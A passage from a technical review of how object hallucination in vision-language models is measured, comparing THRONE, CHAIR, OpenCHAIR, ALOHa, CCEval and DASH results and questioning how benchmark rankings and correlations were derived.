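| LLaVA-Mistral | 86.8 / 71.8 | 58.3 / 39.1 | 77.5 (1) | 51.5 (1) |
| LLaVA-v1.3 | 80.5 / 65.2 | 57.6 / 32.9 | 76.5 (2) | 45.9 (5) |
| InstructBLIP | 70.8 / 74.3 | 54.5 / 37.2 | 76.1 (3) | 48.0 (3) |
| MiniGPT-4 | 81.7 / 59.8 | 53.0 / 32.9 | 75.5 (4) | 44.9 (6) |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 79.0 / 66.6 | 54.5 / 36.0 | 75.2 (5) | 46.8 (4) |
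| LRV-Instruction-v2 | 82.0 / 56.7 | 57.5 / 26.7 | 73.5 (6) | 43.3 (7) |
| Adapter-v2 | 63.6 / 73.3 | 46.7 / 33.9 | 68.7 (7) | 42.8 (8=) |
| Adapter-v2.1 | 63.8 / 73.7 | 46.8 / 34.0 | 68.1 (8) | 42.8 (8=) |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 68.1 / 61.0 | 54.0 / 39.5 | 66.8 (9) | 48.4 (2) |
| mPLUG-Owl | 55.5 / 71.9 | 43.7 / 33.4 | 66.7 (10) | 42.6 (10) |
| Otter-Image | 33.0 / 31.2 | 21.4 / 12.7 | 22.9 (11) | 7.7 (11) |

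Every model does much worse on Objects365 than on COCO. Average precision falls from 69.5% to 49.8%. Taken at face value, this means the models hallucinate about half of the objects they report on Objects365, compared with about 30% on COCO. Average recall falls by about half, from 64.1% to 32.6%.

LLaVA-Mistral, a version of LLaVA built on the language model Mistral, has one of the largest drops in precision, from 86.8% on COCO to 58.3% on Objects365. But the supplement to *THRONE* contains a second set of COCO results for this model, with a precision of 74.7% and a recall of 77.2%. If those are right, precision falls by 16 points instead of 28, about as much as for InstructBLIP. The model ranks first on F0.5 with either set of results.

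### How much of the drop is hallucination?

Objects that the annotators missed don't seem to fully explain why LLaVA-Mistral's precision is lower on Objects365 than on COCO. If the model hallucinated no more on Objects365 and the whole drop came from correct mentions with no matching label, 33% of its correct mentions (1 − 58.3/86.8) would have to lack a label, or 22% using the lower COCO figure. Both shares seem too high for missed objects alone, since descriptions concentrate on prominent objects and the annotators were trying to label everything.

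Finer categories probably add to the problem. Objects365 divides footwear into sneakers, leather shoes, sandals, boots and several other categories. When a description mentions "shoes", the judges may mark several of these as present. Perhaps only one has a label, and the others count as hallucinations. If the judges mark none, recall falls but precision doesn't. On COCO, a manual check of 71 supposed hallucinations found 69 real hallucinations and two confusions between similar objects. *THRONE* has no such check for Objects365, where it would be much more useful because the longer category list has many more similar pairs.

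The judges also have more chances to make mistakes on Objects365, because it has more categories. Suppose that for one absent category in a thousand, they wrongly decide that a description asserts the object. If the description asserts five objects, all correctly, these mistakes would add about 0.08 false ones on COCO and 0.36 on Objects365, lowering precision from 100% to 98.5% and 93.3% respectively. The judges' real error rate on Objects365 is unknown.

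Park and Li (2025), in *GLSim*, note that Objects365 has more labelled objects per image than COCO, and a description of normal length cannot name them all, so recall drops. Leaving out labelled objects is not hallucination, but it lowers a model's F0.5.

These models probably do hallucinate more on Objects365, especially since many of them were trained on COCO. But the 20-point average drop in precision combines real hallucinations with missing labels, mismatched names and judges' errors, and the published results don't show how much each contributes.

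### The model left out of the correlation

If these problems lowered all scores by a similar amount, the ranking would still be informative. *THRONE* reports "a strong Spearman's rank correlation of r=0.900" between model rankings on the two datasets, but this excludes one model that the plot marks as an outlier, and the text doesn't explain why. Based on the scores in the table, the excluded model is probably LLaVA-v1.5, which moves from ninth place on COCO to second on Objects365. No other model moves more than three places.

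The following correlations are calculated from the published F0.5 scores and do not appear in *THRONE*:

| Models included | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| All eleven | 0.70 |
| All except LLaVA-v1.5 | 0.94 |
| All except Otter-Image | 0.60 |
| All except LLaVA-v1.5 and LLaVA-Mistral | 0.91 |

Otter-Image could also be an outlier because its scores are so low, but leaving it out makes the agreement worse. LLaVA-v1.5 is the only model whose removal brings the correlation near 0.9. The correlation in the last row is closest to the printed figure, and using precision and recall to break the tie between the two Adapter models makes it exactly 0.900. Perhaps the team made the plot before adding LLaVA-Mistral.

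Much of LLaVA-v1.5's rise comes from recall. It goes from tenth to third on class-wise recall and from seventh to second on class-wise precision, but only from seventh to sixth on overall precision. The correlation for overall precision, the measure closest to CHAIR_i, is 0.89 with all eleven models included. Ranking models by the share of the objects they mention that are hallucinated therefore gives similar results on both datasets, at least for this group.

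LLaVA-v1.5's COCO score may also be the anomaly. *THRONE* puts the model nine points behind InstructBLIP on COCO, but Deng and colleagues measured a lower CHAIR_i for LLaVA-v1.5 than for InstructBLIP, and Chen and colleagues also found slightly fewer hallucinations in its captions. If something went wrong in the COCO run, leaving the model out would be reasonable. Repeating the run would have been better, though, because a correlation that depends on removing one model after seeing the results is weaker evidence.

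Eleven models are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval around 0.70 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9, and it assumes that the models are independent, although six of them form three pairs of successive versions. On COCO, the models in second to fifth place are within 1.3 points of each other, so their order may be mostly chance. All eleven have about seven billion parameters and date from 2023 or early 2024. The results suggest that a model far ahead of another on COCO will usually be ahead on Objects365 too, but they are weak evidence about models with similar scores or the much stronger models of 2026.

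### Six models in 2026

Few later papers allow the same comparison. *TruthLens* (2026), *Instruction Lens Score* (2026) and Park and Li use both COCO and Objects365, but their main results show how well methods detect hallucinations rather than how often each model hallucinates.

Chen and colleagues also set out to compare detection methods, and repeated their COCO tests on 5,000 images from Objects365. Their tables include the score that a detector would get by guessing at random. For one of their two measures, this equals the share of mentioned objects that count as hallucinated, so it can be used to rank the six models. They identified hallucinations by matching words, as in CHAIR. Ranks are in brackets, with 1 for the lowest rate:

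| Model | COCO | Objects365 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 15.1% (1) | 41.3% (5) |
| InternVL2-8B | 18.3% (2) | 37.1% (3) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.8% (3) | 43.7% (6) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 22.8% (4) | 36.8% (2) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.1% (5) | 39.2% (4) |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 26.2% (6) | 34.4% (1) |

The average rate rises from 21.4% to 38.8%, about the same increase as in *THRONE*. But the order is mostly reversed. InstructBLIP goes from last to first and Gemma 4 from first to fifth, and the Spearman correlation is −0.6. With only six models, two unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about a quarter of the time. The results also don't reproduce *THRONE*'s finding that LLaVA-v1.5 overtakes InstructBLIP on Objects365, since here InstructBLIP overtakes LLaVA-v1.5.

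The three newest models are also the three best on COCO, but all three do worse relative to the other models on Objects365. They may be worse with a wider range of objects, but the scoring could also explain the change. Qwen3-VL writes the longest captions of the six, so it has more chances to mention a small object that the annotators missed. Unlike COCO, Objects365 has no human-written captions to fill gaps in the labels. Word matching also seems to cause more errors for the newer models. When Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 filter out words that did not refer to objects in the picture, such as "phone" in "phone number", it removed 10% to 15% of the matched objects for Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4. The Objects365 list is longer and contains more ambiguous words, such as "watch" and "fan".

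The scorer may be marking more correct mentions as hallucinations on Objects365 than on COCO, judging by where the supposed hallucinations appear in the captions. On COCO, a randomly chosen hallucinated object in a Qwen3-VL caption comes later than a randomly chosen real one 74% of the time. On Objects365 this falls to 57%, where 50% would mean no difference. For LLaVA-1.5-7B the drop is smaller, from 83% to 73%. Correct mentions marked as hallucinations would weaken the pattern in this way, because they should be spread through the captions like other correct mentions.

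If mislabelling were the whole explanation, only about 28% of Qwen3-VL's supposed hallucinations on Objects365 would be real, compared with 69% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's. Their true hallucination rates would be about 12% and 27%, so Qwen3-VL would rank above LLaVA-1.5-7B, as it does on COCO. These estimates are very rough, partly because Objects365 also labels many small objects that models tend to mention late, and correct mentions of those would weaken the pattern even without labelling mistakes. But they show that the reversed ranking could be an artefact of the labels. Checking a few hundred of the supposed hallucinations against the photographs would probably establish whether it is.

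### Is COCO enough?

*THRONE* concludes that performance on a relatively small dataset like COCO indicates how much a model hallucinates in general. There is a reasonable case for this, since COCO's labels are more reliable than those of the larger datasets, and if the rankings match, a tester gains little from asking the judges more than four times as many questions per image.

But Objects365 contains all eighty COCO categories, so some of the agreement between the rankings comes from this overlap. The shared categories make up 22% of the class-wise average, and probably a larger share of the overall figures because they include people, chairs and cars. To test whether the ranking holds for objects such as hats, candles and mirrors, one could calculate precision for only the other 285 categories and compare the resulting ranking with COCO's. The judges' answers contain the data needed for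 this, but *THRONE* doesn't report precision for those categories separately.

The likely exception, LLaVA-1.5, is one of the models that hallucination research studies most often. All three of the detection papers that use both datasets include it. *HaloProbe* (2026) and *HIME* (2026), which propose ways to reduce hallucination, both measure its captions with CHAIR on COCO, and *HIME* calls it one of three "representative" models. If *THRONE* is right about LLaVA-1.5, COCO makes it look considerably worse than its competitors, and a larger vocabulary does not. Because so many papers study this model, it is less reassuring that the rule holds for the other ten.

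Models could rank in exactly the same order on both datasets and still hallucinate at different rates on each. LLaVA-Mistral comes first on both, but 13% of its mentions count as hallucinated on one and 42% on the other. Readers therefore can't use a ranking to work out how often a model will be wrong about the objects in their own photographs.

### Captions and questions rank models differently

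The vocabulary may affect the ranking less than whether the model is writing a description or answering questions. *THRONE* compared its ranking based on descriptions of COCO images with the ranking from POPE's questions, which cover the same eighty categories, and found a Spearman correlation of only 0.2. The correlation with POPE-Complete was 0.4.

Rankings based on descriptions can differ from POPE's. LLaVA-v1.3, for example, ranks second on F0.5 for its COCO descriptions but answers yes to most of POPE's questions about absent objects. Its tendency to agree with the questioner doesn't affect its descriptions, because the prompt for a description doesn't ask about particular objects. *THRONE* also gives an example from LLaVA-v1.5, which described a street scene without mentioning a traffic light, then answered yes when asked whether there was one and added that a man was near it.

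Some of the disagreement may come from the scores. POPE is usually scored by F1, and Neuhaus and Hein found that F1 rankings are very sensitive to labelling errors. The number of models is also small again, so the confidence interval around 0.2 is wide, from about −0.5 to 0.7, and overlaps the interval for the agreement between COCO and Objects365.

The same model sometimes does best on both captions and questions. *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities* (2025) tested several models on 2,000 COCO images, with instructions asking for a short caption or brief description. InstructBLIP had the lowest CHAIR_s and the highest F1 on POPE.

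The abstract of *THRONE* goes further than the correlation of 0.2. It says that when models hallucinate less in answers to questions, they often hallucinate more in descriptions. A coefficient of 0.2 is weak agreement, though, and does not show that the two move in opposite directions. The claim has more support from three pairs of models in which one is the successor of the other. The successors generally do better on POPE, but their descriptions score lower on COCO. On Objects365 this is no longer true:

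| Earlier and later model | COCO, F0.5 | Objects365, F0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter-v2 and v2.1 | 68.7 → 68.1 | 42.8 → 42.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 and MiniGPT-v2 | 75.5 → 75.2 | 44.9 → 46.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.3 and v1.5 | 76.5 → 66.8 | 45.9 → 48.4 |

Two of the three successors improve on Objects365 and the third stays level. The LLaVA result depends on the measure. On Objects365 too, v1.5 has lower overall precision than v1.3 (54.0% against 57.6%), and its higher F0.5 comes partly from higher recall. On COCO, the first two pairs differ by well under one point. So the evidence that getting better at answering questions makes models worse at describing images is mostly LLaVA-v1.5's low score on COCO.

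## Can hallucinations be counted without a fixed list of categories?

A tester can count hallucinations without a fixed list by checking every object that the caption names. Software extracts the objects, and a language model classifies each one as present in the image or absent. An invented corkscrew therefore counts as much as an invented bench, whereas THRONE checks only for categories on a list. The language model still needs a reference to compare the caption with, usually another caption or a set of labels, and a real object missing from that reference can be counted as a hallucination. In a manual check of OpenCHAIR, a test of this kind, nearly half of the objects counted as hallucinated were in the image.

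### OpenCHAIR: images made from captions

Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, didn't label photographs. They wrote captions about unusual objects and generated images to match:

1. They collected the nouns for concrete things in COCO's captions. Llama 2, an open language model, then rewrote the captions with different objects, and the team kept only captions that contained rare ones.
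2. A smaller version of Llama 2 got ten of these captions at a time as examples and wrote new ones, 5,000 in total.
3. Stable Diffusion XL, a program that makes pictures from text, drew one image for each caption.
4. People removed the roughly 3% of images that were poor or didn't match their captions.

The images cover about 2,400 kinds of object, thirty times as many as COCO's labels. Pearls, tricycles, corkscrews and wheelchairs are among them.

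To score a model, the tester asks it to caption the images and extracts the concrete nouns from its captions. For each noun, Llama 2 reads the caption from which the image was made and answers whether such an image contains the object. It does not see the image. "Yes" means that the object is real and "no" that it is hallucinated. The scorer drops objects for which the answer is "unsure", which are fewer than 2% of the total. The score is:

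OpenCHAIR = hallucinated objects ÷ (hallucinated objects + real objects)

OpenCHAIR is CHAIR_i without the fixed category list. Suppose the original caption is "A child playing the drums" and the model writes "A man playing the guitar". CHAIR counts no hallucinations, because it maps both "man" and "child" to the category "person" and has no category for "guitar". OpenCHAIR counts both "man" and "guitar" as hallucinated, which gives a score of 100%.

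### Nearly half of the flagged objects were real

Ben-Kish and colleagues checked OpenCHAIR by hand for captions from four models, and did the same for CHAIR on COCO. The table adds up the published counts for the four models:

| | OpenCHAIR | CHAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Objects checked | 1,712 | 1,712 |
| Hallucinated, according to people | 199 (11.6%) | 45 (2.6%) |
| Hallucinated, according to the test | 364 (21.3%) | 39 (2.3%) |
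| Hallucinations that the test caught | 197 (99%) | 31 (69%) |
| Real objects counted as hallucinated | 167 (11.0% of real objects) | 8 (0.5% of real objects) |

The paper's main comparison uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated objects and the share of real objects that a test classifies correctly. OpenCHAIR scores 0.93 to 0.95, depending on the model, while CHAIR scores 0.77 to 0.90. CHAIR misses more hallucinations partly because its coarse synonym list counts both a goose and a duck as birds.

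Balanced accuracy doesn't show how often OpenCHAIR is wrong when it reports a hallucination. Of the 364 objects it flagged, 167 were actually in the image, so its hallucination rate is almost twice the true one. CHAIR makes few errors and they nearly cancel out, so its rate is close to the true one for the objects on its list. OpenCHAIR is therefore better than CHAIR at catching hallucinations but worse at measuring how common they are.

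Ben-Kish and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the captions used as references. A one-sentence prompt about a corkscrew may not mention a table, but Stable Diffusion has to draw the corkscrew on some surface and may add a table for it. If a model mentions that table, the judge won't find it in the prompt and may answer "no". The opposite error, in which the prompt names an object that Stable Diffusion failed to draw, seems to matter much less, since OpenCHAIR missed only two of 199 hallucinations.

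Even by the human count, the models hallucinated more than four times as often on OpenCHAIR as on COCO. Not all of this difference should be attributed to the wider range of objects, because the four models had been fine-tuned on COCO's captions, and they may also do worse on generated pictures than on photographs, as Ben-Kish and colleagues acknowledge. A tester could separate these causes by comparing COCO objects with other objects within OpenCHAIR's images.

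### Do methods rank as they do on CHAIR?

Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *AdaIAT*, used both tests to compare four ways of reducing hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B. All four change the model's attention, the weight it gives to different parts of its input as it chooses the next word. PAI and HGAI increase attention to the image. IAT and AdaIAT, the paper's own methods, increase attention to the text that the model has already written. The CHAIR scores are for 500 COCO images and the OpenCHAIR scores for 2,000 of the generated ones, all in percent:

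| Method | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | OpenCHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 13.3 | 29.2 |
| PAI | 31.8 | 7.8 | 26.6 |
| HGAI | 31.4 | 6.9 | 26.1 |
| IAT | 29.8 | 9.0 | 25.4 |
| AdaIAT | 31.4 | 8.3 | 25.2 |

All four methods help on every measure, but their ranking varies. HGAI and PAI have the lowest CHAIR_i, while AdaIAT and IAT have the lowest OpenCHAIR scores. The CHAIR_s ranking is closer to OpenCHAIR's than the CHAIR_i ranking is. These differences are weak evidence because they depend on a strength setting that the team tuned for each method. At a slightly higher setting, IAT's CHAIR_i falls from 9.0% to 7.0%, almost level with HGAI, but it also mentions fewer of the objects that are present.

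The methods reduce CHAIR_i by a third to a half but OpenCHAIR by only 9% to 14%. They may work less well on unusual objects, but false alarms could produce the same pattern. If h is the true hallucination rate, a is the share of real objects that the judge wrongly rejects, and the judge catches every hallucination, then:

measured rate = h + a × (1 − h)

Making the captions more accurate can't remove the second part. With a = 11%, as in the manual check, AdaIAT lowers the true rate from 20% to 16%. With a = 20%, it lowers the rate from 11.5% to 6.5%, a slightly larger relative improvement than on CHAIR_i. A value of 20% for a is plausible if LLaVA wrote detailed descriptions, because these mention more of the background than the short captions in the manual check. Only a new check could show how much smaller the real improvement is.

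In a clearer case, CHAIR and OpenCHAIR rank two methods, TLC-A and MOCHa, in opposite orders. TLC-A steers a captioning model away from COCO object names that it has low confidence in. When Ben-Kish and colleagues applied it to BLIP-Large, it cut CHAIR_i from 2.3% to 1.9% but left OpenCHAIR at 19.2%. Their own method, MOCHa, trains the model with rewards for accurate and detailed captions and does not use a list of objects. It reduced CHAIR_i less, to 2.1%, but lowered OpenCHAIR to 18.3%. The results for BLIP-2 show the same pattern. TLC-A appears better on CHAIR because it acts on the same words that CHAIR counts.

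The ranking of models changes less. Ben-Kish and colleagues scored four captioning models on both tests, and BLIP-2 hallucinated least and GIT-Base most on each. BLIP-Base and BLIP-Large swapped places, but four models are too few to establish a general rule.

### ALOHa: matching objects by meaning

OpenCHAIR's judge gives a yes or a no, although some errors are closer to the truth than others. Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHa*, propose a graded score instead. ALOHa works on real photographs with human-written reference captions:

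1. GPT-3.5 lists the objects in the model's caption and in the references. It marks uncertain ones as "possibly", and these do not count against the model. If the caption says "fork or knife", only the better match counts.
2. An object detector trained on COCO adds anything it finds in the image to the reference list. The list also gets a general form of each object, so that "shirt" is acceptable when the reference says "white shirt".
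3. A text model turns every object name into a vector and calculates how similar each name in the caption is to each name in the references, from 0 to 1.
4. An algorithm called Hungarian matching pairs the two lists one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The similarity within each pair is the score of the caption's object, and the lowest score is the score of the whole caption.

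In an invented example, the caption mentions a puppy and a guitar, and the references mention a dog and a chair. The algorithm pairs "puppy" with "dog", which have a similarity of 0.8, and "guitar" with "chair", which have a similarity of 0.2. The caption as a whole scores 0.2, and the guitar is the most likely hallucination.

Similar words can refer to different things, however. For a photograph of a person with an acoustic guitar, ALOHa gave the hallucinated "electric guitar" a high score because the references mentioned a guitar. It can also give correct details low scores. "Cloudy sky" scored only 0.45 for a picture of a cloudy sky because the references didn't mention it. A tester also has to choose a cut-off to turn the scores into a hallucination rate. Petryk and colleagues use 0.5 when they discuss examples.

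Petryk and colleagues tested ALOHa on three sets of captions with known errors. HAT has 400 test captions of COCO images written by captioning models, in which trained people marked every wrong word. FOIL takes human captions of COCO images and replaces one object with a similar one, such as a bus with a car. For nocaps-FOIL, they did the same with nocaps captions, drawing the replacements from the 600 Open Images classes. The most similar class is often a synonym, so they chose a slightly less similar one. This gave 2,500 pairs of correct and altered captions.

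Among captions that contain an error, localisation accuracy is the share in which the measure points to a wrong word. Average precision shows how well the measure separates captions with errors from correct ones. Guessing gives about 34% on HAT and 50% on the other two.

| Test | Localisation, CHAIR | Localisation, ALOHa | Average precision, CHAIR | Average precision, ALOHa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
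| HAT (COCO) | 6.7 | 20.3 | 36.9 | 48.6 |
| FOIL (COCO) | 79.0 | 40.0 | 92.5 | 61.4 |
| nocaps-FOIL, in-domain | 13.5 | 47.4 | 57.8 | 71.8 |
| nocaps-FOIL, near-domain | 17.6 | 47.3 | 59.1 | 66.7 |
| nocaps-FOIL, out-of-domain | 12.2 | 48.8 | 58.1 | 70.9 |

CHAIR does very well on FOIL because the planted errors are words on its list. On nocaps-FOIL, most of the planted errors are not on the list, and CHAIR's localisation accuracy drops sharply. This happens even on in-domain images, which show familiar objects, so the problem is the words in the captions, not the photographs. ALOHa does about equally well on all three nocaps groups, which is the best evidence that it can handle objects outside COCO.

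The abstract of *ALOHa* gives its advantage on nocaps as 30.8%, which is the difference in percentage points between overall localisation accuracies of 45.2% and 14.4%. The 45.2% must be slightly wrong, since an overall accuracy can't be lower than the accuracies for all three groups, but the advantage is large either way.

But ALOHa is not accurate enough to count hallucinations one by one. The object it scores lowest is the planted one in fewer than half of the altered captions. On HAT, whose errors come from real models, it identifies a wrong word in only a fifth of the captions that have one, though some of those errors are wrong verbs or numbers, which no object measure could find. RefCLIPScore is better at detecting that a nocaps caption contains an error, with an overall average precision of 81.3% compared with ALOHa's 69.5%. But it compares the whole caption with the image and the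 references, so it can't identify which object is wrong.

### Captions judged against Visual Genome

Visual Genome's labels name thousands of kinds of object in real photographs, so a judge can check captions against them instead of against a generated image's prompt. *HallE-Control* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach in a test called CCEval. The model being tested describes 100 random Visual Genome images in detail. GPT-4 then extracts the objects from each description and decides which are missing from the image's labels. CCEval reports CHAIR_i and CHAIR_s, as well as coverage, the share of labelled objects that the description mentions.

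Zhai and colleagues also kept track of caption length, and their results for four models show how much it matters:

| Model | CHAIR_i on COCO | Words per caption | CHAIR_i in CCEval | Words per caption | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 9.1% | 43 | 19.7% | 92 | 32.7% |
| LLaVA 13B | 18.4% | 90 | 23.8% | 108 | 33.6% |
| Shikra 7B | 16.6% | 91 | 24.4% | 109 | 33.3% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 1.7% | 2 | 22.3% | 108 | 29.8% |

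InstructBLIP seems to hallucinate thirteen times as often in CCEval as on COCO, but in the COCO test it wrote only about two words per image. LLaVA 13B and Shikra wrote descriptions of more similar length in the two tests, and their CHAIR_i is only five to eight points higher in CCEval. Some of this increase is probably due to the extra words, and some to correct mentions of objects that are missing from Visual Genome's labels.

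With 100 images, CCEval also can't separate models with similar scores. CHAIR_s is 72% for InstructBLIP and 79% for LLaVA 13B, a difference of seven descriptions. Shikra has the highest CHAIR_s of the four models, 83%, although it also has the best F1 on POPE's popular and adversarial questions. This fits *THRONE*'s finding that models rank differently on questions than on descriptions.

*OPERA* (2023), which proposes another method for reducing hallucination, used a similar test called HalluBench. The test has 200 Visual Genome images with detailed descriptions of their objects, and GPT-4 checks the model's text sentence by sentence. The test counts hallucinated sentences and words, both per image and as a share of the text. Wrong colours, positions and relations also count, so a HalluBench score can improve without any change in object hallucination.

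Zhong and colleagues ran this test on their four methods. AdaIAT reduced hallucinated words per image by 17% and hallucinated sentences per image by 26%, more than PAI or HGAI did. HGAI was slightly better when hallucinations were counted as a share of the text, so its descriptions must be longer than AdaIAT's. Zhong and colleagues also found that HGAI makes the model repeat itself, and repeating correct sentences can lower the share that are hallucinated.

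MMHal-Bench is even smaller, with 96 questions, each about one Open Images photograph. A GPT-4 model grades each answer from 0 to 6. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* still reported MMHal-Bench results in 2026, with GPT-4o as the judge. The grades are a useful rough check on whole answers, but they don't give a hallucination rate for objects.

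### Scores change with the judge

CHAIR's word matching gives the same result every time, but a language model's output can vary slightly between runs, and a company may change or withdraw the model. Petryk and colleagues list both as limitations of ALOHa, which relied on GPT-3.5. When they replaced it with Claude Instant, average precision on HAT fell from 48.6% to 41.5%. With Koala, an open model, it was 38.7%, not far above CHAIR's 36.9%. The language models were used only to list the objects in the same captions and references. GPT-3.5 got 3% of the listed objects wrong and Koala 5%, yet their average precision differed by about 10 percentage points.

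OpenCHAIR may depend less on the choice of judge. Ben-Kish and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and calculated how much MOCHa improved four captioning models. The improvements were 16.5% and 16.6% for BLIP-Base, 9.6% and 9.9% for GIT-Base, 8.1% and 6.2% for BLIP-Large, and 4.3% and 2.7% for BLIP-2, so both judges ranked the models in the same order. These are relative improvements, which can be similar even if the two judges produce different hallucination rates for the same model.

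Other figures in the same paper suggest that the rate is not very stable. BLIP-Large has an OpenCHAIR score of 19.2% in the main results and 27.0% in a later experiment, although its CHAIR scores are identical in both. Ben-Kish and colleagues don't explain the gap, which is twice as large as the biggest improvement in the *AdaIAT* comparison. OpenCHAIR scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the judge, images and instructions are the same.

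A manual check of a sample can correct for much of this. In the check of OpenCHAIR, 54% of the flagged objects were real hallucinations. Multiplying the measured rate of 21.3% by 0.54 gives 11.5%, almost exactly the human count. But the tester has to repeat the check for each model, because the share of flagged objects that were real hallucinations ranged from 41% to 65% across the four models.

### Judges that look at the image

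Most of these errors arise because the judge is not given the picture. *OPERA* also reports a test in which GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, judges descriptions of COCO photographs. This removes the need for complete labels, but GPT-4V is also a vision-language model and can hallucinate. If it tends to hallucinate the same likely objects as the model under test, such as a fork beside a plate, it will miss the errors that the test should find.

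*OVFact* (Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues, 2025) instead checks long captions with visual grounding, in which a program tries to locate each named object in the image. The method needs no human-written captions or labels, and the paper reports that it agrees better with human judgements than earlier measures. Its accuracy depends on the grounding program, which, like an annotator, may overlook a real object such as a corkscrew at the back of a drawer.

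## Are rare objects hallucinated more often than common ones?

Most of the objects that models hallucinate in captions of COCO images are common ones, but models seem to wrongly answer yes more often when asked about rare objects. Both results are reasonable to expect. If a model relies on how often objects appeared in its training data, it should hallucinate the most frequent ones, such as people, chairs and cars. But a model trained on few images of accordions should also have trouble recognizing them, so it should make more mistakes about accordions than about chairs.

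Both predictions can be true at once, because "more often" has several meanings. Suppose a model writes captions for 1,000 images:

| | Chair | Corkscrew |
|---|---|---|
| Images that show one | 400 | 5 |
| Captions that mention one | 400 | 5 |
| Wrong mentions | 40 | 2 |
| Share of mentions that are wrong | 10% | 40% |
| Share of images without one whose caption reports one | 6.7% | 0.2% |

The model hallucinates twenty times as many chairs as corkscrews, but a corkscrew mentioned in a caption is more likely to be hallucinated than a mentioned chair.

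Most of the evidence for habit consists of totals, as in the third row. Li and colleagues found that the thirty most common COCO categories make up 67% to 75% of the hallucinated objects in an average image, depending on the model. If models invented all eighty categories equally often, the top thirty would account for 37.5%. But Li and colleagues did not divide these figures by how often the models mention each category, so the figures don't show whether a mention of a common object is less reliable than a mention of a rare one.

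Which objects a model hallucinates also depends on what the caption already says. *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities* found that 20% of LLaVA's hallucinated objects and 16% of mPLUG-Owl's were the object that had appeared most often in training alongside one already named in the caption. Models also differ in which objects they hallucinate. *Prescribing the Right Remedy* (2024) found that MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG both often hallucinated very common things such as people and buildings, but their full lists of hallucinated objects, ranked by frequency, had little in common.

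### Inventing, misnaming and missing

A model can invent an object, misname one that is there, or miss one altogether. Of these errors, only missing an object adds nothing false to a caption. Misnaming an object can count as evidence for either prediction.

*Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models* (Chen, Ma et al., 2024) gives an example in which GPT-4V had to name several marked objects, including a whisk and a knife. It reported a fork instead of the whisk, although it could identify the whisk when asked about it directly. A study would count this as a hallucinated common object (the fork) if it sorted errors by the name the model used, but as an error about a rarer object (the whisk) if it sorted them by what was in the picture.

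Misnaming is hard to separate from invention in practice. *Seeing It or Not?* describes a caption that called other toy animals teddy bears, which is clearly misnaming, and another that reported a cell phone because the image showed an Apple logo, which is somewhere in between. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) shows a microwave that a model took for a television, and estimates that what the model sees causes 80% of hallucinated objects, while language habits cause 8.6%. The 80% are objects that disappeared from the captions when the researchers added heavy noise to the images. This suggests that most hallucinations depend on something in the picture, but it doesn't show that most are misnamed objects, because a fork that the model invents after seeing a plate would also disappear once the plate was unrecognisable.

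### Why COCO can't settle the question

Even COCO's less frequent categories, such as toasters and hair dryers, are household objects with everyday names. A comparison within COCO therefore covers only very common and fairly common objects, and cannot show how a model handles names that were rare in its training data.

COCO photographs also made up much of the training data for the models that Li and colleagues tested. Objects that were common in the test were therefore common in training too, and often appeared in the same kinds of scene. COCO has only eighty categories, so it is difficult to find enough pairs that differ in frequency but are otherwise alike. People, for example, are by far the most common category, but they also differ from toasters in size, how much they move and how many places they appear in.

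LVIS sorts its categories into frequent, common and rare, which would allow a much better comparison. But there seem to be no published hallucination rates for these three groups, so the evidence about rare objects comes from other datasets.

### DASH: searching the web for misleading images

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, searched a very large collection of web images, ReLAION-5B, for pictures that do not show an object but make a model say that they do. They covered 380 categories: all eighty from COCO, 100 each from Objects365 and the image dataset ImageNet, and 100 from Open Images. For each category, the search works as follows:

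1. A language model, Llama 3.1-70B, writes fifty descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object, without mentioning the object or its parts. For a cello, one might describe sheet music.
2. The search uses these descriptions directly or turns them into images first. In the second case, it adjusts each generated image over 25 steps to mislead the model being tested.
3. CLIP finds the twenty web images that best match each description or generated image, which gives 1,000 candidates.
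4. An object detector, OWLv2, looks for the object in each candidate. The search drops every image in which the detector's confidence is above 0.1, and then every image for which the model correctly says no.
5. For each remaining image, the search retrieves fifty similar ones and applies the same two filters. It then groups the images that are left into clusters.

In step 2, the program tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

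loss = −log(probability that the model says yes) − log(1 − detector's confidence that the object is there)

The first term is small when the model answers yes, and the second is small when the detector finds nothing. Without the second term, the easiest way to get a yes would be to draw the object.

This step can lead to images that nobody would have thought to try. For "leopard", one search started from a description of cracks in a rock and ended with a picture of beads, and PaliGemma then reported leopards in real photographs of beads. The method also found more misleading images than the written descriptions did:

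| Model | From descriptions: images | Clusters | From generated images: images | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 99,300 | 1,892 | 221,700 | 3,895 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | 162,400 | 3,632 | 252,000 | 4,632 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | 78,500 | 2,001 | 133,800 | 3,229 |

That makes 19,281 clusters and about 950,000 images, although some images may be counted more than once. Augustin and colleagues checked ten images for each of the 380 categories from one of PaliGemma's searches. The object was present in 5.2% of them, and 7.8% were ambiguous. They also checked PaliGemma's 137 supposed false positives on POPE, where the object was present in 25.5% and 22.6% were ambiguous. A yes counted as wrong is therefore much more likely to be a real hallucination in DASH than in POPE, even though no person labelled the DASH images beforehand.

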